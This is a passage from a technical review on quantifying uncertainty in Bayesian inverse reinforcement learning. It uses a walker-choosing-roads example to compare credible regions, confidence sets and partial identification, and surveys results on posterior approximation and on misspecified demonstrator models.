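| Uniform in $w$ | 1 | 1 dry | 99% | 0.79 to 10 |
| Uniform in $w$ | 0.1 | 1 dry | 95% | 0.74 to 10 |
| Uniform in $w$ | 10 | 1 dry | 95% | 1.92 to 10 |
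| Uniform in $P(\text{dry})$ | 1 | 1 dry | 95% | 0.6 to 3.5 |
| Uniform in $w$ | 1 | 10 dry | 95% | 3.1 to 10 |
| Uniform in $w$ | 1 | 9 dry, 1 muddy | 95% | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| Uniform in $w$ | 1 | 90 dry, 10 muddy | 95% | 2.3 to 3.0 |

Raising the credible level can only enlarge the region. A higher $\beta$ makes each choice stronger evidence, so small penalties become less plausible after a dry choice. With $\beta = 0.1$, the walker is so erratic that the posterior stays close to the prior.

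The change of prior has the largest effect after a single choice. A uniform prior is neutral only relative to a scale, which the analyst has to choose. Spreading the prior evenly over the probability of taking the dry road seems as neutral as spreading it evenly over $w$. However, all penalties above 5 correspond to probabilities above 0.999, so together they get about a thousandth of the prior, and the upper end of the region falls from 10 to 3.5.

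More demonstrations narrow the region if they include both roads. Ten mornings on the dry road still leave the upper end at 10, because an enormous penalty predicts those choices at least as well as a smaller one. If one of the ten mornings is on the muddy road instead, that is strong evidence against enormous penalties, and the upper end falls to 4.2.

### How often the region contains the true reward

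Suppose the true $w$ is 1.6 and the demonstrator model is correct, with $\beta = 1$. An observer who watches one morning reports a 95% region of 1.69 to 10 if the walker takes the dry road and 0 to 2.40 if she takes the muddy one. The region contains 1.6 only when she takes the muddy road, which happens on 45% of mornings, so its coverage is 45%.

Coverage depends on the true $w$. It is 100% for values between 1.69 and 2.40, because both possible reports include them. Above 2.40 it is at least 86%, and just below 1.69 it drops to 41%. Averaged over the uniform prior, it is exactly 95%. More generally, if true rewards occur in a population of walkers with the frequencies given by the prior, and the demonstrator model is correct, then 95% credible regions contain the true reward for 95% of walkers on average, no matter how few demonstrations there are. This does not guarantee 95% coverage for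 any particular walker.

At this fork, with $\beta$ known, more data removes most of the discrepancy. Ten mornings are too few for a walker with $w = 2.6$. She takes the dry road on all ten about 35% of the time, and the credible region is then 3.1 to 10, which excludes 2.6. Over 100 mornings, she is very unlikely to take the dry road every time, and the prior has little effect. If she takes it on 90 of them, the credible region is 2.3 to 3.0, and a standard 95% confidence interval for $w$ is 2.3 to 2.9.

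### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

The two kinds of interval converge in that example because the choice probabilities determine $w$. Most reward functions don't have this property. For any two rewards,

$$\frac{P(R_1|D)}{P(R_2|D)} = \frac{P(D|R_1)}{P(D|R_2)}\times\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

If both rewards lead to the same policy, the likelihood ratio is 1 for any set of demonstrations, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds.

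Suppose the walker is optimal and the observer knows it. If $w$ is above 1.5, she always takes the dry road, so after any number of mornings on the dry road the posterior is the prior, cut off below 1.5 and rescaled. With a uniform prior, the posterior is flat from 1.5 to 10, and any part of that interval with 95% of its length is a valid 95% credible region. If the observer drops the lowest 5%, the region is 1.925 to 10, which is also the limit of the highest-density region as $\beta$ grows. A walker with $w = 1.6$ takes the dry road every morning, so the observer always reports this region, which excludes 1.6. Its coverage for her is therefore zero, even with a correct model and unlimited observations.

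Another analyst may think that large penalties are rare and use an exponential prior with a mean of 1. The same mornings then give a region from 1.5 to 4.5, which always contains 1.6 and never contains 8. The reverse is true of the first analyst's region. The regions differ only because the analysts chose different priors.

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove a general version of this result. They study models in which the data determine a finite list of numbers, but those numbers may not determine the parameter of interest. In the reward problem, these numbers are the choice probabilities. The identified set is the set of all parameter values that unlimited data could not tell apart. Moon and Schorfheide show that, in large samples, highest-density regions exclude parts of the estimated identified set, while confidence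 sets extend beyond its edges. As the sample grows, the credible region therefore tends to lie inside the identified set, and the identified set inside the confidence set.

A noisy demonstrator causes the same difficulty in larger problems, where potential shaping leaves one free number per state. A Gaussian prior centred on zero and the resulting posterior both give higher density to shaped versions with small rewards, although no demonstration supports this preference. The interval for a single state's reward may be narrow because of the demonstrations or because of the prior, and recomputing it under a wider prior is a quick test.

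### Credible sets for the choice probabilities

Economists fix the coverage problem by computing a posterior for the choice probabilities, which the data determine, instead of for the reward. The analyst forms a 95% credible set for these probabilities and reports every reward consistent with at least one member of that set. If the credible set contains the true probabilities, the reported set contains the whole identified set, including the true reward. The method puts no prior on the rewards within the identified set, so it cannot exclude any of them as improbable.

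*Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models* (Kline and Tamer, 2016) shows that in large samples the posterior for the choice probabilities is approximately normal and no longer depends on the prior, so conclusions about the identified set do not depend on the prior either. It also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a 95% credible set for the identified set to be a 95% confidence set for it as well. This equivalence is pointwise, meaning that coverage approaches 95% for any one demonstrator as the data grow, but there may be no single sample size that is large enough for every demonstrator.

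Their method also lets an analyst compute the posterior probability that a particular reward could have produced the data, that every reward consistent with the data has some property, or that at least one does.

Suppose the observer's only assumption about the walker's slips is that she takes the better road on more than half of mornings. The identified set for $w$ is then 1.5 to 10 if the share of dry mornings is above one half, and 0 to 1.5 if it is below. With a uniform prior on that share, one dry morning leaves a 25% posterior probability that the share is below one half. The 95% credible set for the share includes values on both sides of one half, so the reported set for $w$ is the whole interval from 0 to 10, and one morning rules out no values. After nine dry mornings out of ten, the probability of a share below one half is only 0.6%, so the reported set is 1.5 to 10, which correctly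 includes 1.6.

Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, apply the approach to sequences of decisions between two actions. They allow preference shocks to follow any distribution, not just the usual extreme value distribution, so the rewards are even less determined. They sample the choice probabilities by MCMC, discard those that no reward and shock distribution could produce, and recover the consistent rewards separately. They note that the same samples can be used to construct confidence sets.

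Their test case is Rust's model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, with data generated from known rewards and extreme value shocks. When they kept the assumption of linear rewards but dropped the one about the shocks' distribution, the identified set included parameter values five times the true ones. Without linearity, it included rewards that differed from the true ones by more than three orders of magnitude. Much of the precision in the usual estimates came from the assumed distribution of the shocks.

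But predictions of behaviour after a change in the environment were much more precise. For most observed states, the identified set of choice probabilities after the change was small compared with ordinary sampling error. Predictions can be fairly precise even when the reward is very uncertain, so an analyst who needs a particular prediction should compute it across the credible set rather than report only the uncertainty in the reward.

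Norets and Shimizu (2023), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend this to more than two actions, where computing the identified set directly is very difficult. They model the unknown shock distribution as a mixture of extreme value distributions and infer the number of components from the data. They give a posterior over rewards and a way to compute confidence sets for the identified set. In a model of medical care and absence from work, relaxing the assumption about the shocks increased uncertainty about the parameters and predictions.

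Another fix keeps the reward as the target but uses a class of priors instead of one. Kline and Tamer describe 2012 work by Kitagawa in which the analyst specifies one prior for what the data can determine and allows many priors for the rest. The bounds on the posterior over this class give a credible set that is also a valid confidence set. For the optimal walker, a set that must contain 95% of the probability under every prior on the interval from 1.5 to 10 must include both ends, since for each end some prior puts nearly all its weight there.

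### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that none of this shows a mistake, because the 95% level of a credible region is a degree of belief, not a guarantee of coverage. Kline and Tamer themselves count it as an advantage that the Bayesian approach relies only on the observed data and needs no distribution over hypothetical repetitions. For someone who sees only one batch, the probability of being right about this walker seems more relevant than a frequency over batches that nobody will collect.

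The reply is strong when the prior contains real information. Suppose earlier surveys show that few walkers have a $w$ between 1.5 and 1.925. It is then reasonable to leave out that range, and an observer who reports on thousands of walkers will be right for 95% of them. Reporting the whole feasible set instead would discard what the surveys found.

It is weaker when the analyst chose the prior for convenience, as is common with uniform and Gaussian priors over rewards. Enough data overrides a careless prior when the parameter is identified, but for rewards that the data can't separate, the prior determines the answer at every sample size. The resulting narrow region looks just like one produced by informative demonstrations. Kline and Tamer argue that the identified set should be the target of inference, because the data show only that the true value lies somewhere in it. Molinari (2020),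 in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, adds that reporting such sets lets readers see how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from each added assumption.

An analyst can report both a set derived from the choice probabilities and a credible region inside it. The behaviour has ruled out the rewards outside the set, while the region contains those the analyst considers likely. Rewards in the set but outside the region are left out because of the prior.

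Safety is another reason to prefer the wider set. Averaged over the prior, a 95% region contains the true reward 95% of the time, but it fails for people whose preferences are unusual under the prior. In the example of the optimal walker, it fails for the same people every time.

### What more demonstrations achieve

Posterior consistency means that the posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. Kline and Tamer note that it holds for choice probabilities under very general conditions, including that the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the true probabilities. The posterior for rewards can only concentrate on the identified set. Norets and Shimizu prove this for their model, covering both the reward parameters and the shock distribution.

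*Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* describes the limit in more detail for parameters that satisfy a set of inequalities, as the rewards of an optimal demonstrator do. As data accumulates, the posterior density falls exponentially fast at points a fixed distance outside the identified set. If the set has an interior, the density there stays above a positive constant. More data therefore quickly rules out rewards outside the set but never singles out one inside it.

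Consistency also depends on which states the demonstrator visits. In states she never reaches, the posterior depends on the prior and on what her behaviour elsewhere implies. If the demonstrator model is wrong, the posterior concentrates around the pseudo-true reward, the one whose predicted behaviour is closest to the real behaviour, instead of around the identified set.

#### Fixing one reward by convention

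Another way to get an ordinary interval is to normalise the reward, which means adding a condition that only one member of each equivalence class satisfies. Economists often set the reward of doing nothing to zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this convention for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator. The analyst chooses a reference policy $\mu$ and a number $g(s)$ for each state, and requires that

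$$\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,R(s,a) = g(s).$$

This condition fixes the free number in every state. With $\alpha = 1$, the analyst first estimates the demonstrator's policy $\pi$, then solves a linear equation for a function $Q$,

$$Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s) - g(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s')\,Q(s',a'),$$

and recovers the unique normalised reward:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s)\,Q(s,a') + g(s).$$

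The paper bounds the error of this estimate for a finite sample. The reward is now a function of the policy and the transition probabilities, so a confidence set for them also gives a confidence set for the reward.

At the walker's fork, the normalisation is the step cost of 1 together with the known $\beta$. If she takes the dry road on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ mornings, the estimate and its approximate standard error are

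$$\hat w = \frac{1}{2}\left(3+\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\right), \qquad \text{s.e.} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}}.$$

With 90 dry mornings out of 100, this gives $2.60 \pm 0.33$, the confidence interval that nearly matched the credible region.

Such an interval is for the normalised reward. If doing nothing isn't worth zero to the demonstrator, the interval can be very narrow and still miss her actual reward, and more data will only make it narrower. Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every reward in the class gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition model and the discount factor stay the same. A confidence interval for that difference therefore doesn't depend on the normalisation. The normalisation does matter in a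 new environment, where Norets and Tang show that convenient choices can lead to wrong predictions.

The normalisation can sometimes come from evidence instead of convention. In medicine, for example, historical outcomes under standard care could supply the average reward $g(s)$ in each state. A restriction on the form of the reward can also replace the normalisation. Norets and Tang show that if rewards are linear in a few known features, and those features vary enough between actions and states, the choice probabilities determine the weights. Requiring only that the reward be strictly increasing or strictly concave can shrink the identified set but never reduce it to a point.

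### How approximate posteriors change the width

All these guarantees assume that the analyst has computed the posterior correctly. This is hard in large problems because every proposed reward requires solving a planning problem. Approximating the posterior can make the region wider or narrower for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations or the prior.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the cost by sampling values instead of rewards. Finding $Q^*$ from a reward requires planning, but finding the reward from $Q^*$ takes one step:

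$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

The resulting algorithm, ValueWalk, is still an MCMC method, so it assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior. It scales better than PolicyWalk but remains too slow for problems with many dimensions.

Variational methods are faster. They search a simple family of distributions, often Gaussian, for the member closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar introduced the first such method for this problem, AVRIL, in 2021. One neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, another gives a single estimate of $Q^*$, and a penalty with weight $\lambda$ keeps the two roughly consistent. Bajgar and colleagues argue that this design makes the region too narrow. A single $Q^*$ corresponds to a single optimal policy, so the variance of the reward leaves out the uncertainty about which policy is optimal.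 They also found that the width is very sensitive to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too low, the posterior reverts to the prior, and if it is too high, the posterior collapses towards a point.

Their own method, QVIRL, fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the values of $Q^*$, including their correlations. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action's value in a state doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. The values can therefore be very uncertain even when the differences between them are well known. The maximum in the equation for $R$ isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian that has a simple formula.

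Bajgar and colleagues compared the three methods in 100 random gridworlds with 64 states each. They drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution and generated five demonstrations of five steps each, with $\beta = 2$. The 90% credible interval for a state's reward contained the true value 88.8% of the time for ValueWalk, 90.1% for QVIRL and 52.1% for AVRIL. For intervals around the expert's action probabilities, the rates were 91.0%, 91.3% and 72.7%.

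An AVRIL interval labelled 90% therefore missed the true reward nearly half the time, even though the demonstrator model was correct. Bajgar and colleagues are assessing a competitor to ValueWalk, which members of their team created. But they used separate gridworlds to choose the $\lambda$ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk's posterior, so they did not handicap AVRIL through poor tuning.

Because the rewards were random draws, the results for ValueWalk and QVIRL show that the regions have the right coverage on average over such draws, but not that they have 90% coverage for any fixed reward. A correctly computed posterior should guarantee this average coverage when its prior matches the distribution of the draws. The intervals also apply to one state at a time. If misses in different states were independent, all 64 intervals would contain their true values in only about one gridworld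 in 850. A region for the whole reward function has to account for all states jointly, so it can't be the box formed by the separate intervals.

Good coverage at 90% may not extend to higher levels either. Bajgar and colleagues also computed a cautious policy under each method's posterior, maximising the average return over the worst 10% of cases. They evaluated these worst cases under ValueWalk's posterior, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100. ValueWalk's policy scored 62.1 and QVIRL's 49.7. They take this as a sign that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior, where the edge of a 99% region lies, less accurately than its centre.

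## Mathematical results when the demonstrator model is wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes that the demonstrator behaves as the model describes. Suppose two walkers each have a true mud penalty of $w = 2$, so the dry road is worth $-7$ to them and the muddy road $-8$. Each walker has an observer who uses a standard demonstrator model that does not match that walker's behavior.

The first walker is optimal and takes the dry road every morning. Her observer models her as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and starts from a uniform prior on $w$ between 0 and 10. Under that model, a walker with $w = 2$ would take the muddy road on 27% of mornings, so the observer treats her consistency as evidence of a much stronger dislike of mud. The 95% region still contains 2 after one morning, but it is 2.2 to 10 after two and about 4.2 to 10 after 100.

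The second walker is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and takes the dry road on 73% of mornings, but her observer assumes that she is optimal. While she has taken only the dry road, the feasible set is 1.5 to 10, which is correct. But an optimal walker uses both roads only if they are equally good, so once she has taken each of them, the set shrinks to the single value $w = 1.5$. The set contains 2 only if she has never taken the other road, which has a probability of 73% after one morning, 4% after ten and 0.2% after 20.

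The second failure is worse in larger problems. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator eventually takes every action in every state she visits, and each new action turns one of the inequalities that define the feasible set into an equation. If she visits every state, the only rewards left are those under which all policies are optimal, so the observer concludes that she has no preferences.

Neither observer would discover the mistake by checking the model's fit. A Boltzmann-rational walker with $w = 10$ takes the dry road almost every morning, and an optimal walker with $w = 1.5$ may split her mornings in any proportion, including 73 to 27.

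### The pseudo-true reward

We can see where a posterior goes under a wrong model by comparing two rewards. Let $\pi$ be the demonstrator's real policy and $\pi_R$ the policy that the model predicts for reward $R$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the prediction fits, averaged over the states she visits:

$$K(R) = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_R(a|s)}\Big].$$

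By the law of large numbers, the log-likelihood ratio of two rewards grows in proportion to the difference between their divergences. After $n$ demonstrations the posterior odds are roughly

$$\frac{P(R_1|D)}{P(R_2|D)} \approx \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}\, e^{\,n\,(K(R_2)-K(R_1))}.$$

The reward with the smallest divergence eventually becomes more probable than every other. This is called the pseudo-true reward, and it need not be the true one if the model is wrong. For the first walker, the divergence is $K(w) = \log(1+e^{-(2w-3)})$, which is 0.313 at $w = 2$ and 0.007 at $w = 4$. Each dry morning therefore multiplies the odds of $w = 4$ against $w = 2$ by 1.36, and after 100 dry mornings the odds are about $2\times 10^{13}$ to 1.

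Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein–von Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that in smooth models with a unique pseudo-true value, the posterior becomes approximately normal and narrows around that value at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. The first walker's case is less regular because her pseudo-true penalty is 10, the observer's cap. The posterior moves away from the true penalty and toward 10, but slowly. The lower end of the 95% region is still only 5.2 after 1,000 mornings and 6.3 after 10,000.

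Raising the credible level only delays the failure. After 100 dry mornings, the posterior probability that $w$ is 2 or less is below $10^{-16}$, so the 99.9% region excludes 2 as well. At any fixed level below 100%, the region permanently excludes 2 after enough mornings.

### Wrong centre, wrong width

A wrong model can put the region in the wrong place, give it the wrong width, or both. For a single unknown number, let $V$ be the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the pseudo-true value, and let $J/n$ be the sampling variance of its average slope there. The posterior variance is about $1/(nV)$, while the variance of the estimate across samples is $J/(nV^2)$. These are equal when the model is correct, because then $J = V$. Under a wrong model, $J$ and $V$ can differ, which makes the region too narrow if $J > V$ and too wide if $J < V$.

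A posterior can have the correct centre but the wrong width when the demonstrator repeats choices out of habit. Suppose a walker with $w = 2$ chooses a road each Monday by the Boltzmann rule and keeps to it until Friday. Her long-run share of dry mornings is still 73%, so the posterior concentrates around 2. But the observer treats each week's five walks as independent choices, when she made only one choice, so $J$ is five times $V$. In large samples, a nominal 95% region then contains 2 only 62% of the time. More data doesn't make this coverage worse, and a nominal level of about 99.999% would restore it to 95%.

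A wrong demonstrator model can also shift the posterior's centre. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational walker has $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, but the observer assumes $\beta = 2$. The pseudo-true penalty is then 1.75. By the usual normal approximation, with samples of 100 mornings, the 95% interval contains 2 in fewer than 1% of samples and the 99.9% interval contains it in 13%. With 400 mornings, the 99.9% interval almost never contains it. Corrected posteriors that replace $1/(nV)$ with $J/(nV^2)$ would help with the habitual walker but not with this one, because they correct the posterior's width without moving its centre.

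### Which errors each model tolerates

A region with the wrong centre may still be good enough for the observer's purpose. For example, a region of 4.2 to 10 gives the right answer if the observer only wants to send a robot down the road the first walker would choose. Skalse and Abate built a framework around this idea in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and extended it in a longer article, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026.

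Let $f$ be the assumed demonstrator model and $g$ the real one, where each maps a reward function to a policy. With unlimited data, the observer sees the policy $g(R)$ exactly and returns some reward $\hat R$ that explains it, so that $f(\hat R) = g(R)$. The model $f$ tolerates $g$ if every such $\hat R$ is equivalent to the true $R$ for the intended use. Skalse and Abate study two kinds of equivalence. Under the first, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, which is enough for someone who will optimise the reward fully. Under the second, they must rank all policies in the same order. The definition of tolerance also requires that $f$ be adequate for the intended use when it is correct, and that $g$ never produce a policy that $f$ cannot.

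Most of the results follow from one lemma. If the observer's model $f$ is adequate when correct, it is robust to a demonstrator who actually follows $g$ exactly when $g$ amounts to replacing the reward with an equivalent one and then applying $f$. An observer with the wrong model can therefore still draw adequate conclusions only if the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for someone with equivalent preferences.

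| Assumed model | Deviations tolerated if only the optimal policies matter | Deviations tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the model is too ambiguous even when correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided that her likeliest actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those that match the entropy-maximising policy of some reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong $\alpha$ |

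The lemma explains the first row. If an optimal demonstrator uses every optimal action, replacing her reward with another that has the same optimal policies does not change her behaviour, so the model is not robust to any different behaviour. For example, the second walker's observer concludes that $w = 1.5$ and that the two roads are equally good, although the walker loses a point every time she takes the muddy one.

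The Boltzmann model can be somewhat wrong without changing the inferred ranking of policies, because its predictions depend on the scale of the reward and the ranking does not. An error in $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that a continuous model whose predictions never depend on the scale of the reward must predict the same policy for every reward, so they expect other noisy models to have a similar tolerance.

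But this tolerance depends on leaving the scale free. In the walker example the step cost is fixed at 1, so an error in $\beta$ changes $w$ instead. Suppose $w$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 1, but the observer assumes that $\beta$ is 0.5 and so infers a penalty of 6.5. The observer's predictions are still correct at the usual fork. At the new fork, where the muddy road is better for penalties below 5, the observer wrongly predicts that the walker will avoid the mud.

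The condition for the Boltzmann model in the middle column seems to allow many kinds of demonstrator. It doesn't restrict how often the demonstrator makes mistakes or which wrong actions she favours. It also covers the optimal walker, apart from the technicality that her probability of taking the muddy road is exactly zero. Skalse and Abate think most sensible algorithms would treat that zero as a small positive number.

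But the condition excludes anyone whose most common choice is a mistake. A walker may usually take the short road because he doesn't know it is muddy, or a traveller may usually take the direct train even though another route is slightly faster. An entropy-maximising model can describe the traveller, but an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly conclude that the direct train is his best route. Many of the biases that psychologists describe are systematic in this way, so the theorem is less reassuring about human errors than about random ones.

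### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition model under either equivalence. Skalse and Abate (2023) supposed that small errors in these would still lead to a similar ranking of policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) tested this using a measure of distance between rewards and found that it does not hold.

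Their measure, called a STARC metric, first standardises each reward by removing the parts that never affect the ranking of policies. It replaces $R$ with the smallest reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, then scales that reward to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the ordinary distance between their standardised versions, so exact opposites are at the maximum distance of 1.

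Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor $\gamma_1$ but the demonstrator uses a different one, $\gamma_2$. Skalse and Abate prove that, however close the two are, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the true and the inferred reward. A distance of 0.5 is a large error, equivalent to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. The same result holds for any error in the transition model, whether the observer or the demonstrator has misjudged the environment.

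The proof uses the paper's theorem that a set of rewards identified at one discount factor has diameter 1 when measured at any other. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour at $\gamma_2$ can therefore be almost exact opposites at any other value. The observer has to give the same answer for both, so the answer is at least about 0.5 from one of them. If we measure distance at $\gamma_2$ instead, the same argument applies to pairs of rewards that produce the same behaviour under the observer's model, which uses $\gamma_1$.

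A small error in the assumed discount factor can reverse the ranking of two options. For example, a woman can pay 900 now for something that will be worth $x$ to her next year. She discounts by 0.9 and $x$ is 1,005, so the purchase is worth $0.9 \times 1{,}005 - 900 = 4.5$ to her. The observer uses a noisy model with the right $\beta$ and correctly infers the 4.5 from how often she buys, but assumes that she discounts by 0.91. The estimate of $x$ is then $904.5/0.91$, or about 994, which is about 1% too low. An agent that discounts by 0.9 and uses this estimate will refuse the purchase, because $0.9 \times 994$ is less than 900.

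The loss in this example is 4.5 on an outlay of 900. The STARC metric still assigns the reversal the maximum distance, because it scales every reward to length 1 and so discards how much is at stake. This kind of reversal is possible when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, which happens everywhere in a reward with large shaping terms. The theorem does not establish how often real preferences have this form.

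It may also be impossible to get the discount factor exactly right, because much evidence suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the near future, instead of by a constant factor. Even if the model accounts for this, Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of such agents generally contains too little information to determine the correct optimal policy.

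### Small errors of any kind

A demonstrator model can be slightly wrong about more than the discount factor. Suppose the real policy is always within some small distance $\delta$ of the predicted one, whatever the reason. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward is then guaranteed to be within $\epsilon$ of the true reward if and only if the model predicts policies more than $\delta$ apart for any two rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart. No continuous demonstrator model satisfies this condition under the STARC metric for any $\epsilon$ below 1.

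For example, with $\beta = 1$, the walker takes the dry road on 49.5% of mornings if the penalty is 1.49 and on 50.5% if it is 1.51. The two penalties rank the roads in opposite orders, but a shift of one percentage point in her behaviour is enough to change the inferred penalty from one to the other.

In the journal version, Skalse and Abate point out that their proof only causes trouble for rewards very close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have, and they suggest excluding small rewards. The theorem in their 2024 paper shows that this is not enough, because it still applies if every reward has the same length. At $w = 1.5$, the walker's rewards are far from zero, but the difference between the roads is small. To work, a restriction would have to exclude near-ties between policies, and the observer would then need a reason to believe that the demonstrator is never nearly indifferent.

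*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) instead measures the error by the squared distance between the true reward parameters $\theta^*$ and the maximum-likelihood estimate $\tilde\theta$. In large samples this estimate converges to the pseudo-true reward, so the paper's theorems also apply to the centre of a credible region.

Their first theorem shows that a small error in the demonstrator model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a demonstrator whose policy has a KL divergence from the model of less than $\varepsilon$ in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error of the estimate is more than half of the largest possible. This demonstrator's most likely actions are exactly those in the dataset,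 so the failure isn't due to an unlucky sample.

The construction adds a tall, very narrow spike of probability at each action in the dataset, but only when the reward is $\theta^*$. The spikes are so narrow that they contain almost no probability and hardly change the divergence. But all the data lie on them, so under the real policy the data are overwhelming evidence for $\theta^*$. The assumed model has no spikes, so an observer who uses it may estimate a reward at the opposite end of the range from $\theta^*$. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice, since the demonstrator would need a special preference for exactly the actions the observer recorded and none for the actions next to them.

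### When the error is bounded

Their second theorem rules out such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward at a rate of at least some constant $c > 0$. Hong and colleagues assume it of both the real policy and the model, and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,K(\theta^*),$$

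where $K(\theta^*)$ is the divergence between the real behaviour and the model's prediction for the true reward. If this divergence is halved, the bound is halved too.

With unlimited data, the model is the only part that must be log-concave for the bound to hold. The estimate $\tilde\theta$ has the highest average log-likelihood in the model, and the curvature makes the average at $\theta^*$ lower by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. No prediction has a higher average log-likelihood than the real policy, whose average exceeds the one at $\theta^*$ by exactly $K(\theta^*)$. The squared distance is therefore at most $2K(\theta^*)/c$.

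The bound is more useful when $c$ is larger. For a Boltzmann-rational walker with $\beta = 1$, the curvature is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is her probability of taking the dry road. If we know that $w$ is between 1 and 3, $c$ is 0.18 and the squared error is at most 11 times the divergence. If $w$ can be anything from 0 to 10, $c$ is $1.7\times10^{-7}$ and the factor is about 12 million. The condition still holds over this wider range, but the bound is useless because a walker with a penalty of 8 behaves almost exactly like one with a penalty of 10.

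The condition can also fail outright. According to Hong and colleagues, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it doesn't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. This fails in a small gridworld they describe, where going up is optimal when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The condition also fails for the optimal walker, because her probability of taking the dry road is constant for $w$ above 1.5 and has no curvature there, so the theorem doesn't apply to the first observer.

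Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by particular biases. For a discount factor of $\gamma^*$ that the observer takes to be $\tilde\gamma$, with rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ and $|A|$ actions, they obtain

$$K(\theta^*) \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

The corresponding bound for mistaken beliefs about the environment is proportional to the error in the transition probabilities, and its constants are also large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is 4.4, whereas a model that predicted choices by tossing a coin would have an error of at most 0.69. The formula shows that the error goes to zero as the discount factor is corrected, but it is too loose to set the width of a reported region.

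### Why both sets of theorems are true

According to Skalse and Abate, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong, while Hong and colleagues bound the damage in proportion to the error. They measure the damage differently. In the investment example, the estimate of $x$ is off by about 1%, which is a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's, because the estimate reverses the ranking of the two options.

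The results also concern different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best and leave ambiguity as a separate question. Strong log-concavity also implies a unique best fit, because a log-likelihood that curves downward in every direction has only one peak. When all reward functions are allowed, strong log-concavity never holds, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing the likelihood. The pairs of rewards in Skalse and Abate's proofs exist only because the likelihood is flat in directions like these.

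Hong and colleagues' two theorems are compatible because the demonstrator in the negative one is chosen after the dataset is known, while the positive one averages over the datasets that a smooth demonstrator would produce. They note the same contrast in Bayesian work on other problems, where Owhadi and others (2015) found that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions and Sprungk (2020) found that inference is stable under another measure of similarity.

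Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters predicts behaviour poorly. Doubling a reward can change its parameters a lot without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues had already explained that they can't bound the loss in performance without knowing where the reward will be used, because some environments amplify any disagreement. They also concede that a better measure of similarity would improve their results.

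Which result applies to a reported set of rewards depends on what is known beforehand. Hong and colleagues' bound applies if the reward has a few parameters that the behaviour determines well, and mistakes between nearly tied options do little harm. In their experiments, the reward error fell as the human model improved. Skalse and Abate's theorems apply if the reward can be any function of states and actions. Between these cases, restricting the rewards can help, but only if the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. Skalse and Abate also warn that a restriction can work trivially. For example, if only one transition has any reward, a wrong discount factor is harmless because the discount factor doesn't affect the best policy.

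### Inferring the irrationality as well

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that behaviour can't separate the demonstrator model from the reward, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. If they are right, we can't avoid assuming a demonstrator model by inferring it from behaviour together with the reward.

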